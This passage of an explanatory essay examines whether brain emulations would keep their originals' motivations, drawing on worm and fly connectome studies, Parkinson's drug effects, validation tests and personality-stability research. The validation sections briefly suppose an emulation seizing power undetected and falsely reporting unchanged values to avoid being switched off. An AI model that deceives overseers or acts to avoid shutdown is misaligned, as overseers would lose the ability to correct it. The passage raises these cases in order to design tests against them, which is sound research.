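If Byrnes is right, a copy must accurately reproduce both the person's learned values and their steering circuits. The learned values sit mostly in cortical synapses, and a good scan can find at least the strengths of those synapses. The steering circuits are probably much the same from one person to the next, so researchers could study them in many brains, but the circuits rely heavily on peptides and hormones, which scans show poorly. An emulation with an accurate cortex and faulty steering circuits would start with the person's values and then gradually unlearn them.

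According to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain assembles fear or affection on each occasion, using learned concepts and predictions about what the body will soon need, rather than dedicated innate circuits. If she is right, a project would have no small set of emotion circuits to check, and signals from the body would matter more because every emotion would draw on them.

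Byrnes's view has the better evidence for basic drives, because experimenters can make a well-fed mouse eat by switching on certain cells in its hypothalamus. The evidence is much thinner for guilt, loyalty and compassion, the motivations that would make people want an emulated safety researcher. Byrnes himself treats how human social instincts work as an unsolved problem.

### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

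Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* since 1986. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT's McGovern Institute who wants to build a digital worm brain, says nobody has managed to emulate the worm's brain activity from that map. If wiring were enough to predict what an animal does, it should have worked first in this worm. In the institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Deng concludes that researchers also need the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

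Bargmann and Marder (2013), in *From the connectome to brain function*, explained why a map of connections might not be enough to show how a circuit behaves. They reviewed small circuits whose wiring was already known, including the worm's and a cluster of neurons that drives a crab's stomach. Neurons have dynamics of their own, so the same inputs can produce different outputs. Neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust whole circuits) can change which connections matter, so one wiring diagram supports several patterns of activity. Circuits also run in parallel, so finding a route from a smell to a movement doesn't establish that the animal is using it. Bargmann and Marder saw these features in the vertebrate retina too and suggested that animals generally share them.

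Ten years later, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the worm's wiring directly. They engineered worms whose neurons responded to purple light and glowed when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron in its head for a fraction of a second, watched the others, and moved to another neuron 30 seconds later. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, had a reliable functional connection.

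They compared the results with a computer model. They took its connections from the wiring diagram, guessed from gene activity whether each one excites or inhibits, and used common assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons that the model predicted would respond strongly did respond more on average. But over all the pairs its R² was below zero, so it predicted the size of responses worse than guessing the average every time would have. When the researchers gave every existing connection the strength and sign that best fit the results, without adding new connections, the predictions improved but were still poor.

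Some of the missing signals bypassed the wiring. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that could not properly release the packages carrying neuropeptides and some other modulators. These worms had fewer functional connections, which matched the wiring diagram somewhat better but still not well. In 53 pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably affected the other in normal worms but not in the mutants, apparently because the chemicals normally drift between those neurons through the surrounding fluid. Some of these signals arrived in under a second, though many biologists think of peptides as slow.

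This makes it hard to treat neuromodulation as a slow background process that could be left out of a first emulation and added later. It is weaker evidence about wiring itself, because the model's assumptions about timing and other properties may have been wrong, as Randi and colleagues acknowledge. The worms were also immobilised and unusually sluggish. And a chemical that drifts easily across a worm's head may not get far in a much larger human brain.

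Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped where neuropeptide signals could go. They started from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible peptide-receptor pairings and kept the 92 gene pairings with the strongest interactions. They counted a connection wherever one neuron made the peptide, another made the matching receptor, and the two lay close enough. Even with a cautious limit on distance, the resulting network contained 34% of all possible connections between neurons, compared with 2.5% for the network of synapses. Only about 5% of the pairs with a peptide connection also had a chemical synapse between them.

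The 34% is an inference about possible signals, since Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues did not measure peptides passing between neurons, and many of these routes may be unimportant or rarely active. Some do affect the worm's behaviour. *Neuropeptides encoded by nlp-49 modulate locomotion, arousal and egg-laying behaviours* reports that peptides from one gene influence all three. Mammals use peptide signalling too. Humans have a similar number of peptide receptor genes as worms, and most neurons in a mouse's cortex make several peptides and several receptors for them. Fifty approved drugs for people act on peptide receptors, including treatments for insomnia.

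Wiring data is still useful. Turaga's *Building a connectome constrained model of the fruit fly visual system* describes a model that began with measured connections in a fly's motion-detecting pathways and agreed with recordings of neural activity from 26 studies. But modellers know what that circuit is for, and detecting motion is a well-defined task. Nobody can specify in the same way what a person's circuits for caring about her friends should compute. Modellers also still sometimes leave out the chemical signals. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* notes that its simulations omit signalling outside synapses and argues that they are useful anyway. That is reasonable for a study of how groups of neurons synchronise, but simulations with that omission would be a poor basis for claiming to have copied what an animal wants.

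### Drugs that change what people want

In Parkinson's disease, cells that make dopamine die, and doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine at its receptors. Some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop, binge on food or pursue sex compulsively, sometimes for the first time in their lives.

The largest early study of the problem was by Weintraub, Koester, Potenza and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*. They assessed 3,090 patients, and the raters did not know which drugs each patient was taking. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* adds that the study picked patients at random from scheduled clinic visits in the United States and Canada, and that a manufacturer supported it. The medical news site MDedge reported the figures from an earlier conference poster. Of patients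 on agonists, 17% had at least one current disorder, against 7% of the others. Agonists raised the odds of all four disorders:

| Disorder | On a dopamine agonist | Not on one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Problem or pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

A single interview can't show that the drug came before the disorder, and doctors don't prescribe agonists at random. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2018) addressed part of this problem by following patients over time. According to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*, there were 411 patients, who had all had the disease for five years or less at the start. Over five years, about 46% developed a disorder. The disorders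 were about four times as common among people who had ever taken an agonist, and higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with more disorders. The disorders gradually cleared up after patients stopped taking the agonist. The study found no strong link with levodopa, the other main treatment, which the brain converts into dopamine.

Reported rates of impulse control disorder depend on how researchers define and look for it. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found it in 15.4% of Luxembourg patients on dopamine agonists and 6.9% of those not on them. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson’s disease* cites a study in which more than a quarter of patients had it at any one time. The link with agonists is consistent and, together with the effects of dose and of stopping the drug,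 makes a good case that the drug causes many of these changes.

Two further studies suggest that the risk of impulse control disorders depends on both the drug and the patient. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson’s Disease*, compared agonists in Hong Kong and found a lower risk with bromocriptine than with pramipexole or ropinirole, although all three imitate dopamine. In a Spanish study of 613 patients, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, the affected patients more often had an impulsive personality or a history of such problems before they fell ill. The same chemical change seems to affect people differently, so an emulation's builders couldn't assume that an error that was harmless in one volunteer would be harmless in another.

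The main lesson for emulation is that a person's priorities can change a great deal while she keeps her memories, her intelligence and nearly all her wiring. But we can't convert a dose of pramipexole into a percentage error in a simulated receptor, and these patients also had a brain disease that affects dopamine itself. It is also somewhat reassuring that about five in six patients on agonists had none of the four disorders when the raters assessed them.

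### Losing part of the frontal lobes

Damage to the lower and inner parts of the frontal lobes can change motivation just as much. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had been a successful accountant and a respected family man before surgeons removed a tumour and some surrounding tissue. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost a series of jobs, went bankrupt in a business venture that people had warned him against, and divorced twice. When researchers gave him social and moral problems on paper, he could usually say what a sensible person would do.

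EVR's case shows that a person can lose the ability to live by their values but still reason well about them, so an emulation could pass an interview about its values and still fail to act on them. One case can't establish how often this happens, and people with frontal damage vary widely. The comparison is also imperfect, because a lesion removes tissue, while a flawed emulation would more likely have every part in place but many of them slightly wrong.

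### Are the update rules the fragile part?

The 2026 essay that compared faulty update rules to long-term drug use also claims more broadly that forward dynamics are fairly robust, while update rules are sensitive to small molecular changes. Its evidence for robustness is that people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. As evidence for sensitivity, it mentions antidepressants that alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines that impair memory formation, sleep loss, and a common variant of the COMT gene, which helps break down dopamine. The essay links this variant to differences in cognitive style.

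The evidence from lost tissue is weaker than the essay's argument needs. A brain that copes with losing some of its neurons may not cope with the same small error in all of them, which is what a wrong model of a neuron would produce. General anaesthetics leave every neuron in place but abolish consciousness by changing how some channels and receptors behave. A fault in a single sodium channel gene can cause severe epilepsy. Being able to think and speak is also the wrong test of whether motivations survive, as EVR's life after surgery shows.

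The drug evidence also doesn't separate the effects of forward dynamics from those of learning. Benzodiazepines strengthen fast inhibitory signals between neurons and can calm an anxious person within an hour, before she has learned anything new. This change in forward dynamics alters what she wants to do. Dopamine agonists could work either by making a bet more tempting in the moment or by distorting what the brain learns about betting. The gradual recovery after patients stop the drug fits either explanation. The COMT variant is a weak example because pooled studies have found that its effect on cognition is very small.

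A better reason to worry about update rules is that their errors accumulate. Suppose a faulty rule weakens an emulation's reluctance to deceive people by 0.1% a day. Nobody would notice the change after a week, but after a year the loss would be 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. Real errors may not compound so regularly, and brains have mechanisms that pull runaway synapses back towards normal, but an emulation would have those mechanisms only if its builders had copied them too. Errors in forward dynamics, by contrast, are present from the first minute, when people are watching closely and can compare the emulation with recordings of real brains.

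Update rules will probably cause more trouble than forward dynamics, mainly because researchers can't measure them well and errors in them take a long time to appear. It is much less clear that update rules are more sensitive. The worm results suggest that even a few seconds of forward dynamics are harder to get from a scan than the essay assumes.

### How much error is still human?

Human brains vary a great deal in all of these respects. People carry different versions of the genes for receptors and enzymes, go through puberty and menopause, take antidepressants for decades, and lose neurons as they age, yet they remain recognisably human. An emulation that needs only human motivations, not those of a particular person, might therefore tolerate fairly large errors.

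The Parkinson's evidence partly supports this. Patients on dopamine agonists developed stronger appetites for money, sex, shopping and food, which are all ordinary human motivations. If typical emulation errors similarly exaggerate or dampen existing drives, many emulations would have motivations within the human range.

Although these values vary among living people, a combination of values from different people may not work, even if each is normal on its own. The parameters in a working brain have adjusted to one another during development, and a high value of one can compensate for a low value of another. In 2002, Jorge Golowasch and colleagues, who were modelling crab neurons, reported that if they averaged the channel conductances of several model neurons that behaved alike, the resulting neuron could behave differently from all of them. Each of its conductances was well within the normal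 range, but none of the working neurons had that combination. An emulation that combined one volunteer's wiring with average receptor values from an atlas and learning rules from donated tissue would carry the same risk on a much larger scale.

Gene combinations that produced a brain unable to develop or function have mostly died out, but no such process has removed a modelling team's mistakes. The natural range of each parameter on its own would therefore be a poor guide for building a generic emulation. The team would need a whole set of parameters that work together, preferably checked in animals first. With such a set, the emulation probably wouldn't need to copy any one person's synapses.

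Keeping a particular person's motivations, rather than human motivations in general, requires copying her synapses and leaves much less room for error in the chemistry. Suppose a scan captures a cautious researcher's wiring perfectly, but the builders give her emulation another healthy adult's dopamine system, adjusted so that everything runs smoothly. The emulation would still seem human, but it might enjoy taking risks more than she did.

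## How could anyone tell that the motivations were copied?

Nobody has yet had to judge whether a human emulation kept its original's motivations, but in 2026 neuroscientists argued publicly about the easier question of whether a company had copied a fruit fly. On 8 March, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced on X that his company had done so. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal". The accompanying video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself, and eating. He also said that a successful human upload would be aligned and have the person's own values and moral intuitions.

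### What Eon's fly computed

Two days later the company published a more careful technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Most of the brain model came from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues. It contains about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections, taken from a map of an adult fly's brain. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which replaces the separate ion channels in Hodgkin and Huxley's equation with one steady leak:

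τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + input

Here τ sets how fast the voltage V returns to its resting level. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The strength of each connection follows one rule:

strength = W × number of synapses × sign

The sign of a connection is positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if it inhibits it. Software guesses the sign from microscope images. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that every neuron in Shiu and colleagues' model has the same threshold and timing, and that they found W, a single number for the whole brain, by trial and error.

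Eon connected this brain to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints, in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something happens to the body. Virtual dust lands on the antennae, say, or a leg touches sugar, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and activity spreads along its connections.
3. The software reads a handful of output neurons. Two of them control steering, another sets forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
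4. Controllers in the body model convert these signals into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The controllers in the fourth step had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn a command such as "forward" into coordinated steps. Eon simulated none of them. More than a thousand descending neurons also carry signals out of a fly's brain. Eon used only a few of these, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affected the body. They also included a model of the visual system, but described its activity as "somewhat decorative" because it hardly influenced what the simulated fly did.

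### The objections and Eon's reply

The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the whole brain model. If the script made the body groom when dusty, feed on contact with sugar and otherwise walk forward, the video would look much the same. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body that can already balance and step can turn even noisy or badly timed signals into a convincing stride. The simulated arena may also have been so simple that the fly had only one sensible option at each moment.

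Other critics complained that they couldn't check the claim. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had released code for the brain model, which was already public science, but not for the new part, the connection to the body. Andregg had claimed "91% behavior accuracy". *The Verge*'s article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) quotes Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, saying that the technical post still didn't explain this figure. Eon's launch announcement, reposted in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, credits the 2024 brain model with 95% accuracy at predicting motor behaviour. That model had no body, so its score can't show how closely the fly in the video behaves like a real one.

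The model has crude estimates of neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University went slightly too far in telling *The Verge* that it lacked both.

Andregg stood by his claim when *The Verge* put the criticisms to him. He accepted that the fly wasn't a perfect replica, but said uploading comes in "different levels" and compared Eon's fly to a start-up's minimum viable product. Shiu was more modest. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he said Eon's fly was not a full copy of a real fly and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

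Andregg is right that fidelity comes in degrees. But if low fidelity is enough for an upload, the 2024 brain model was already one before Eon gave it a body, as *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out. Eon's fly also has no single original whose habits it could be compared with, because the brain map and the body came from different animals. Carboncopies would call a model generic if it carried no particular individual's memories, and by that standard Eon's fly is at best an attempt at a generic fly.

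### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

In a related experiment, described in *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated fly the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs.

Brunton and colleagues built the worm's network from its wiring diagram, again basing the strength of each connection on the number of synapses. The fly body had 148 sensors reporting the positions and movements of its legs and body, and they connected these sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They placed an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the 42 actuators that move the fly's legs. They trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies in recordings, and left the worm's own connections unchanged.

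The result walked with very realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. Brunton and colleagues call it biologically meaningless. All the learning took place in the added network, and they suggest a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's.

*The digital sphinx* didn't test that suggestion, and *eLife*'s reviewers noticed. The journal published the preprint with its reviews in August 2026, judging the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid. One review asked for versions with a shuffled worm connectome or a random network, which would show whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. Two reviewers thought it might have. Worms crawl by rhythmic undulation and flies walk by rhythmic stepping, so the training could have found and used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. That might not work for non-rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight.

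The sphinx isn't a reconstruction of Eon's fly either. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, but Eon describes hand-chosen connections and controllers trained by imitation. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement without the code. In both cases, much of the lifelike movement came from components trained to copy real flies. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes an earlier network, trained on recordings of real flies, that could make a simulated body walk and fly along complicated paths.

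Brunton and colleagues needed only one example to make their point, and it holds despite the reviewers' doubts about rhythm. Lifelike behaviour doesn't show that the mechanism was copied, as with the trained parts that might fill gaps in a scan. This matters more for motivations than for walking. A wrong mechanism that produces good walking in the laboratory will probably do so elsewhere, but one that produces considerate behaviour under examination may stop doing so when the circumstances change.

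### Predictions that nobody fitted in advance

A better sign is a correct prediction about data that the modellers didn't use to build the model. Shiu and colleagues (2024) have some of the best results of this kind. They activated the sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons in a model of the fly brain and watched which others fired. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste in real flies and neurons that flies need to start feeding. The team also used it to predict which cells in the feeding region would trigger the motor neurons, then activated those cells in living flies with light and checked the behaviour. When they activated the model's touch-sensing neurons for the antennae, activity spread to a small set of neurons already known to control grooming.

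W was the only strength tuned, so the right answers could not have come from adjusting thousands of connections individually. This is decent evidence that the fly's wiring accounts for much of these reflexes.

BAAIWorm, a detailed worm simulation that Zhao and colleagues also published in 2024, offers weaker evidence of this kind. Its neurons have realistic shapes, and its simulated body zigzags towards an attractive smell as real worms do. But Zhao and colleagues had tuned the network to match recordings of real worms' neural activity, and reproducing a familiar movement is easier than predicting the result of a new experiment. When they altered the network's structure, its activity and movement changed. Biologists could now test whether the same alterations have the same effects in real worms.

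Since then, fly researchers have filled one of the gaps in Eon's demonstration. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presents the first adult fly map to join the brain to the nerve cord. In 2025 Sarah Pugliese, working with Brunton and others, simulated nerve cord wiring and identified a circuit that could generate the rhythm of walking, so moving the legs may not always require a separately trained controller. A map of a male fly's whole central nervous system followed in September 2026, and hobbyists soon produced demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of visual input.

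None of these models has predicted a change in what an animal wants. Eon concedes that its fly largely lacks hunger, learning and hormonal change, so it would presumably respond to sugar the same way after a large meal as after a day without food. Real flies accept weaker sugar and tolerate more bitterness when starved than when fed, and a model that predicted the size of this shift without being fitted to it would be a modest start on copying motivation. Success in flies may also transfer poorly to people, whose loyalties are mostly learned. Mineault notes that one fly's brain is wired much like another's and that this wiring drives function, while learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does.

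### Comparing choices

If scanning kills the original person, researchers can't question her alongside her emulation. Before the scan, they must collect all the data about her that they will want for comparison.

The simplest test is to give the emulation choices that the original has already made and count how often it chooses the same way. Language models, which are nothing like emulations, already do fairly well at this. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a standard social survey as that person would. The models matched people's answers about 69% of the time. The same people, retaking the survey two weeks later, matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time, so the models did 85% as well as the people themselves. The models did noticeably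 worse at predicting how people would play economic games.

Such percentages can make an imitation seem more faithful than it is. In a 2025 study, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" from detailed data about individuals and tested them in 19 experiments. The twins matched people's answers with about 75% accuracy, but personas built from demographic facts alone did just as well. The personal data did improve the correlation between twins' and people's answers, but only to about 0.2. People agree with one another about many things, so an imitation can score well without capturing anything distinctive about the person. A useful test would concentrate on questions where the original's answers are unusual, and would report how well a stranger of similar background scores.

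Suppose a researcher answers 200 value-laden questions before her scan, such as whether she would report a friend's faked result. A month later, still before the scan, she answers them again and agrees with herself on 170, or 85%. Her emulation agrees with her first answers on 164, or 82%. If we treat the two rates as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 200) ≈ 0.037

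That is 3.7 percentage points, more than the 3-point gap. The data fit both an emulation that is as consistent as she is and one that is 10 points less consistent. The project would need about 2,400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point gap. Comparing the answers question by question might reduce this number.

The totals also don't show the direction of the disagreements. The researcher changed her mind on 30 questions, perhaps with no pattern. If most of the emulation's 36 disagreements lean towards taking risks or deceiving colleagues, something has gone wrong, even though the totals are nearly equal. The emulation may also remember the first questionnaire and repeat her answers, so some questions should be new to it. The project could reserve some questions that she answered only in a sealed session after taking a drug that blocks new memories.

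More questions wouldn't help much with the choices that matter most for safety. If all 200 questions offered a chance to seize power undetected and the emulation refused every time, its true rate of accepting could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the usual statistical rule for zero failures (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). At that rate, if a thousand copies each had one such chance, about 15 would take it. This estimate also assumes that the emulation would act as it had answered, which EVR, the accountant with frontal-lobe damage, often failed to do.

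### Drugs and lost sleep

One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked how Brunton and colleagues would have known that their model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way. The best answer is probably to disturb the model and the real animal in the same way and see whether they respond alike. With an emulated person, operators could imitate a sedative by altering the receptors it acts on, or keep her awake for a night. They would then compare her mood, mistakes and choices with the original's under the real drug or real sleep loss.

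Some of these responses are personal enough to help identify someone. In 2004 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues reported keeping 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours, three times each. Some were affected much more than others, and the same people tended to be affected most each time. If an emulation reproduced its original's pattern without having been fitted to it, that would be much better evidence of a copied mechanism than a good questionnaire score.

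The emulation mustn't know which drug it is getting. People can roughly predict how a sleepy or drunk person behaves, and so can language models. An emulation that knew the drug could therefore imitate its effects, even unintentionally. The modellers could also have tuned the receptors until familiar drugs had the expected effects, so the test should include drugs they never used for fitting.

If the emulation responds to the drug differently from the volunteer, the emulated brain might still be accurate, because the simulation of the drug could be wrong. It might, for example, ignore how the liver breaks the drug down. A matching response can also mislead, since most people become drowsy on a sedative and the emulation might have a typical person's chemistry rather than the volunteer's. A drug that acts within an hour mainly tests forward dynamics, so it would reveal little about faulty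 update rules. Repeated doses over weeks would test those rules better but be far more demanding for both the volunteer and her emulation.

Carboncopies wants validation to cover the brain model's internal activity as well as behaviour, by checking whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as the living animal's. Perturbation makes this check more informative. If a volunteer's brain activity had been recorded with and without the drug, her emulation would need to reproduce both her behaviour and her brain activity at the same dose, which is much harder to do by accident. For now, though, these recordings would have to be coarse.

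### Friends, colleagues and family

People who know the original can notice changes that no questionnaire covers. A colleague of twenty years might realise that the emulation no longer admits when a problem is beyond its ability, or has become a little too pleased with its own ideas.

However, they mostly know her by her manner, which is easy to imitate. In a 2023 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained the 2020 language model GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writing, then asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. Experts on Dennett's work saw his answer to each question beside four of the model's and picked the right one only about half the time. That was well above the 20% expected from guessing, but poor for people who knew his views so well, against a model that is now very old.

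Friends of the person who was scanned may also want the emulation to be her, especially if the scan killed her, while others may reject it because it sounds odd through a loudspeaker. They should therefore judge without knowing whether they are talking to an accurate emulation, and researchers should measure which differences they can detect. One way to do this is to have them also judge recordings of the original, a language model's imitation of her, and an emulation that engineers have made less cautious. If her friends accept the less cautious version, their approval of the main one is weak evidence that her motivations were copied. Making such a version raises ethical problems. Even perceptive friends have also rarely seen how she behaves with the powers that an emulation might have.

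### The emulation's own report

An emulation can also report whether it still cares about what it used to care about. It has an advantage over everyone else because it remembers caring, so it might notice that it has lost interest in a former passion before its behaviour changes.

People are surprisingly bad at noticing when someone has swapped their stated values for different ones. In a 2012 experiment by Lars Hall and colleagues, people filled in a paper survey of moral opinions and then explained their answers. Before they explained them, a hidden trick reversed the meaning of two statements, so that people seemed to have endorsed the opposite of what they had just said. About 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the position they had rejected minutes earlier. The trick changed the record of their opinions, not their brains, so it isn't a close model of a faulty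 emulation, but it does show that a confident, well-argued account of one's values can be wrong.

An emulation would be using her copied brain to inspect herself. If the copying had weakened her discomfort about deceiving people, it might also have weakened her discomfort at discovering the change. She could then sincerely report that nothing important had changed. She would also have an obvious reason to say so if the operators planned to switch off any emulation that failed their tests.

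An emulation's report that her motivations have changed is more useful than a report that they haven't. Suppose she says that she remembers loving her brother but now feels nothing when she thinks of him. She has little reason to invent this, and it gives the engineers a specific fault to look for. The lack of feeling might instead come from the shock of waking without a body, so the engineers would want to ask again after she has had time to adjust.

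## Would an emulation's motivations last?

An emulation of a careful researcher could pass every test on the day she wakes and still want something different ten years later, even if nobody edits her. Errors in her update rules may add up. She may also change as anyone does, through work, argument and disappointment. And she may live in very odd circumstances, with a simplified body, few of her old friends, a mind that runs faster than theirs, and perhaps centuries of subjective life.

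*Alignment as uploading with more steps* is hopeful about emulation but expects drift. After a one-time upload, the emulation's state of mind would gradually diverge from the original person's, and the emulation would have to keep studying her to keep understanding her goals. Even a near-perfect match would probably break down eventually, the paper suggests, leaving an emulation that cares about her original at least a little.

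### Changed compared with whom?

The obvious way to measure drift is to compare the emulation with the original on the day of the scan. But a living woman of 50 also differs from herself at 40, and nobody concludes that her brain has copied itself badly. The right comparison is with the original as she would have become after the same experiences. In shorthand:

M_em(E) − M₀ = [M_em(E) − M_orig(E)] + [M_orig(E) − M_orig(N)] + [M_orig(N) − M₀]

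M₀ is what the original wanted on the day of the scan, E is everything the emulation has been through since, and N is an ordinary life of the same length. The three brackets stand, in order, for copying errors, unusual circumstances and ordinary change. Nobody can subtract one person's motivations from another's, but the equation helps to distinguish problems that need different repairs. If an emulation spends six years alone on a proof and becomes suspicious of everyone, her engineers might look for a faulty receptor. But if the original would have become just as suspicious after the same six years, the copy isn't at fault and the emulation needs company.

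Nobody can observe M_orig(E), because the scan may have killed the original, and if she survived, she is having different experiences from the emulation. M_orig(E) also has no single correct value. Identical twins who grow up in the same house turn out noticeably different, so the same experiences could have led the original to become any of a range of people. At most, a project could show that the emulation falls within that range, which it would have to estimate from other people.

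This comparison tests whether the copy is faithful, but a faithful copy can still be unsafe. Ten years in a data centre might have made the original bitter too. Under Carlsmith's rule, an accurate emulation who has become bitter is still an enhanced human, because bitterness is a human motivation. But her operators would have lost their reason for trusting her, since the original's good record predates those ten years.

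### How much living people change

Most studies report rank-order stability, which is the correlation between people's positions in a group at one time and their positions later. A correlation of 1 means the order hasn't changed. The order can stay the same even if everyone changes by a similar amount, so researchers also track the group's average.

*Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis led by Wiebke Bleidorn, pools 189 sets of results on rank-order stability, covering 178,503 people. Stability rose through childhood and adolescence, then levelled off in young adulthood, with little sign of a rise after 25. Average scores moved towards greater maturity, and emotional stability kept increasing throughout life. Measures of maladaptive traits, which would worry an emulation's operators most, were less stable than measures of adaptive ones.

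Researchers have studied values much less. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues questioned 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. Averaged over ten values, rank-order stability was .69 across the first interval and .77 across the second. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports that values with a moral side, such as materialism and unmitigated self-interest, were nearly as stable as personality traits over three years. Both declined on average, which most people would consider an improvement.

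Longer studies of values are rare. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, by Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. *Are values stable throughout adulthood*, by Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), used two German panels and found that values go on developing in adulthood, though more slowly than before, contrary to the consensus in the field. The first panel was a representative sample, and the second was 1,209 highly educated peace activists, perhaps the closest this research comes to a group chosen for its convictions. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, the first panel ran for 26 years and the second for 18, while most other longitudinal work on adult values covers between three months and three years.

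Personality research covers longer periods. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, returned to a group of 1,208 Scots whose teachers had rated them on six characteristics, such as perseverance and conscientiousness, in about 1950. Of these, 174 agreed to take part again. They rated themselves on the same six characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to do the same. None of the characteristics showed a reliable positive correlation across the 63 years, and the highest was only .12. Harris and colleagues also summarise earlier studies that had found more continuity:

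| Group | Ages | Interval | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 men, by questionnaire | Middle age to about 77 | 30 years | .28 to .74 |
| Harvard alumni | About 22 to 67 | 45 years | .19 to .38 |
| 799 Hawaiians, rated by teachers as children | 6–12 to middle age | About 40 years | .00 to .29 |
| 171 Scots, rated by teachers at 14 (excluding three with dementia) | 14 to 77 | 63 years | None reliably above zero |

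The Scottish result is weak evidence that people's personalities change completely over a lifetime. Teachers rated each characteristic only once, and different people did the rating 63 years later. Even when participants were rated at the same age, 77, their ratings of themselves correlated only .26 to .48 with ratings by people who knew them well. When Harris and colleagues used a model that allowed for differences between raters, they found correlations across the 63 years of .26 for stability of moods and .22 for conscientiousness, although the second just missed statistical significance. *Sixteen going on sixty-six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) avoided the change of raters by using self-reports from 1,795 Americans at both ends of a 50-year interval. In Neuroscience News' *16 Going On 66*, Rodica Damian says that people's rankings relative to one another stayed fairly consistent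 and that people on average became more conscientious and agreeable, though some changed in harmful ways.

The person scanned to make an emulation would presumably be an adult, so the closest match is the men in the first row, who changed much less than the children did. But at five times human speed, an emulation would live through 26 years, the length of the longest values panel, in just over five calendar years, and through the 63 years of the Scottish study in under 13. Nobody has data on what people are like after 200 years.

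### What a constant rate would do

Suppose we could score an emulation's likeness to her original, for instance by the share of the original's distinctive choices she would still make. If likeness fell by 2% or 5% per subjective year (both rates are invented), the share left after n years would be 0.98ⁿ or 0.95ⁿ respectively.

| Subjective years | Calendar years at five times human speed | Left at 2% a year | Left at 5% a year |
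|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 2 | 82% | 60% |
| 50 | 10 | 36% | 8% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% | Under 1% |

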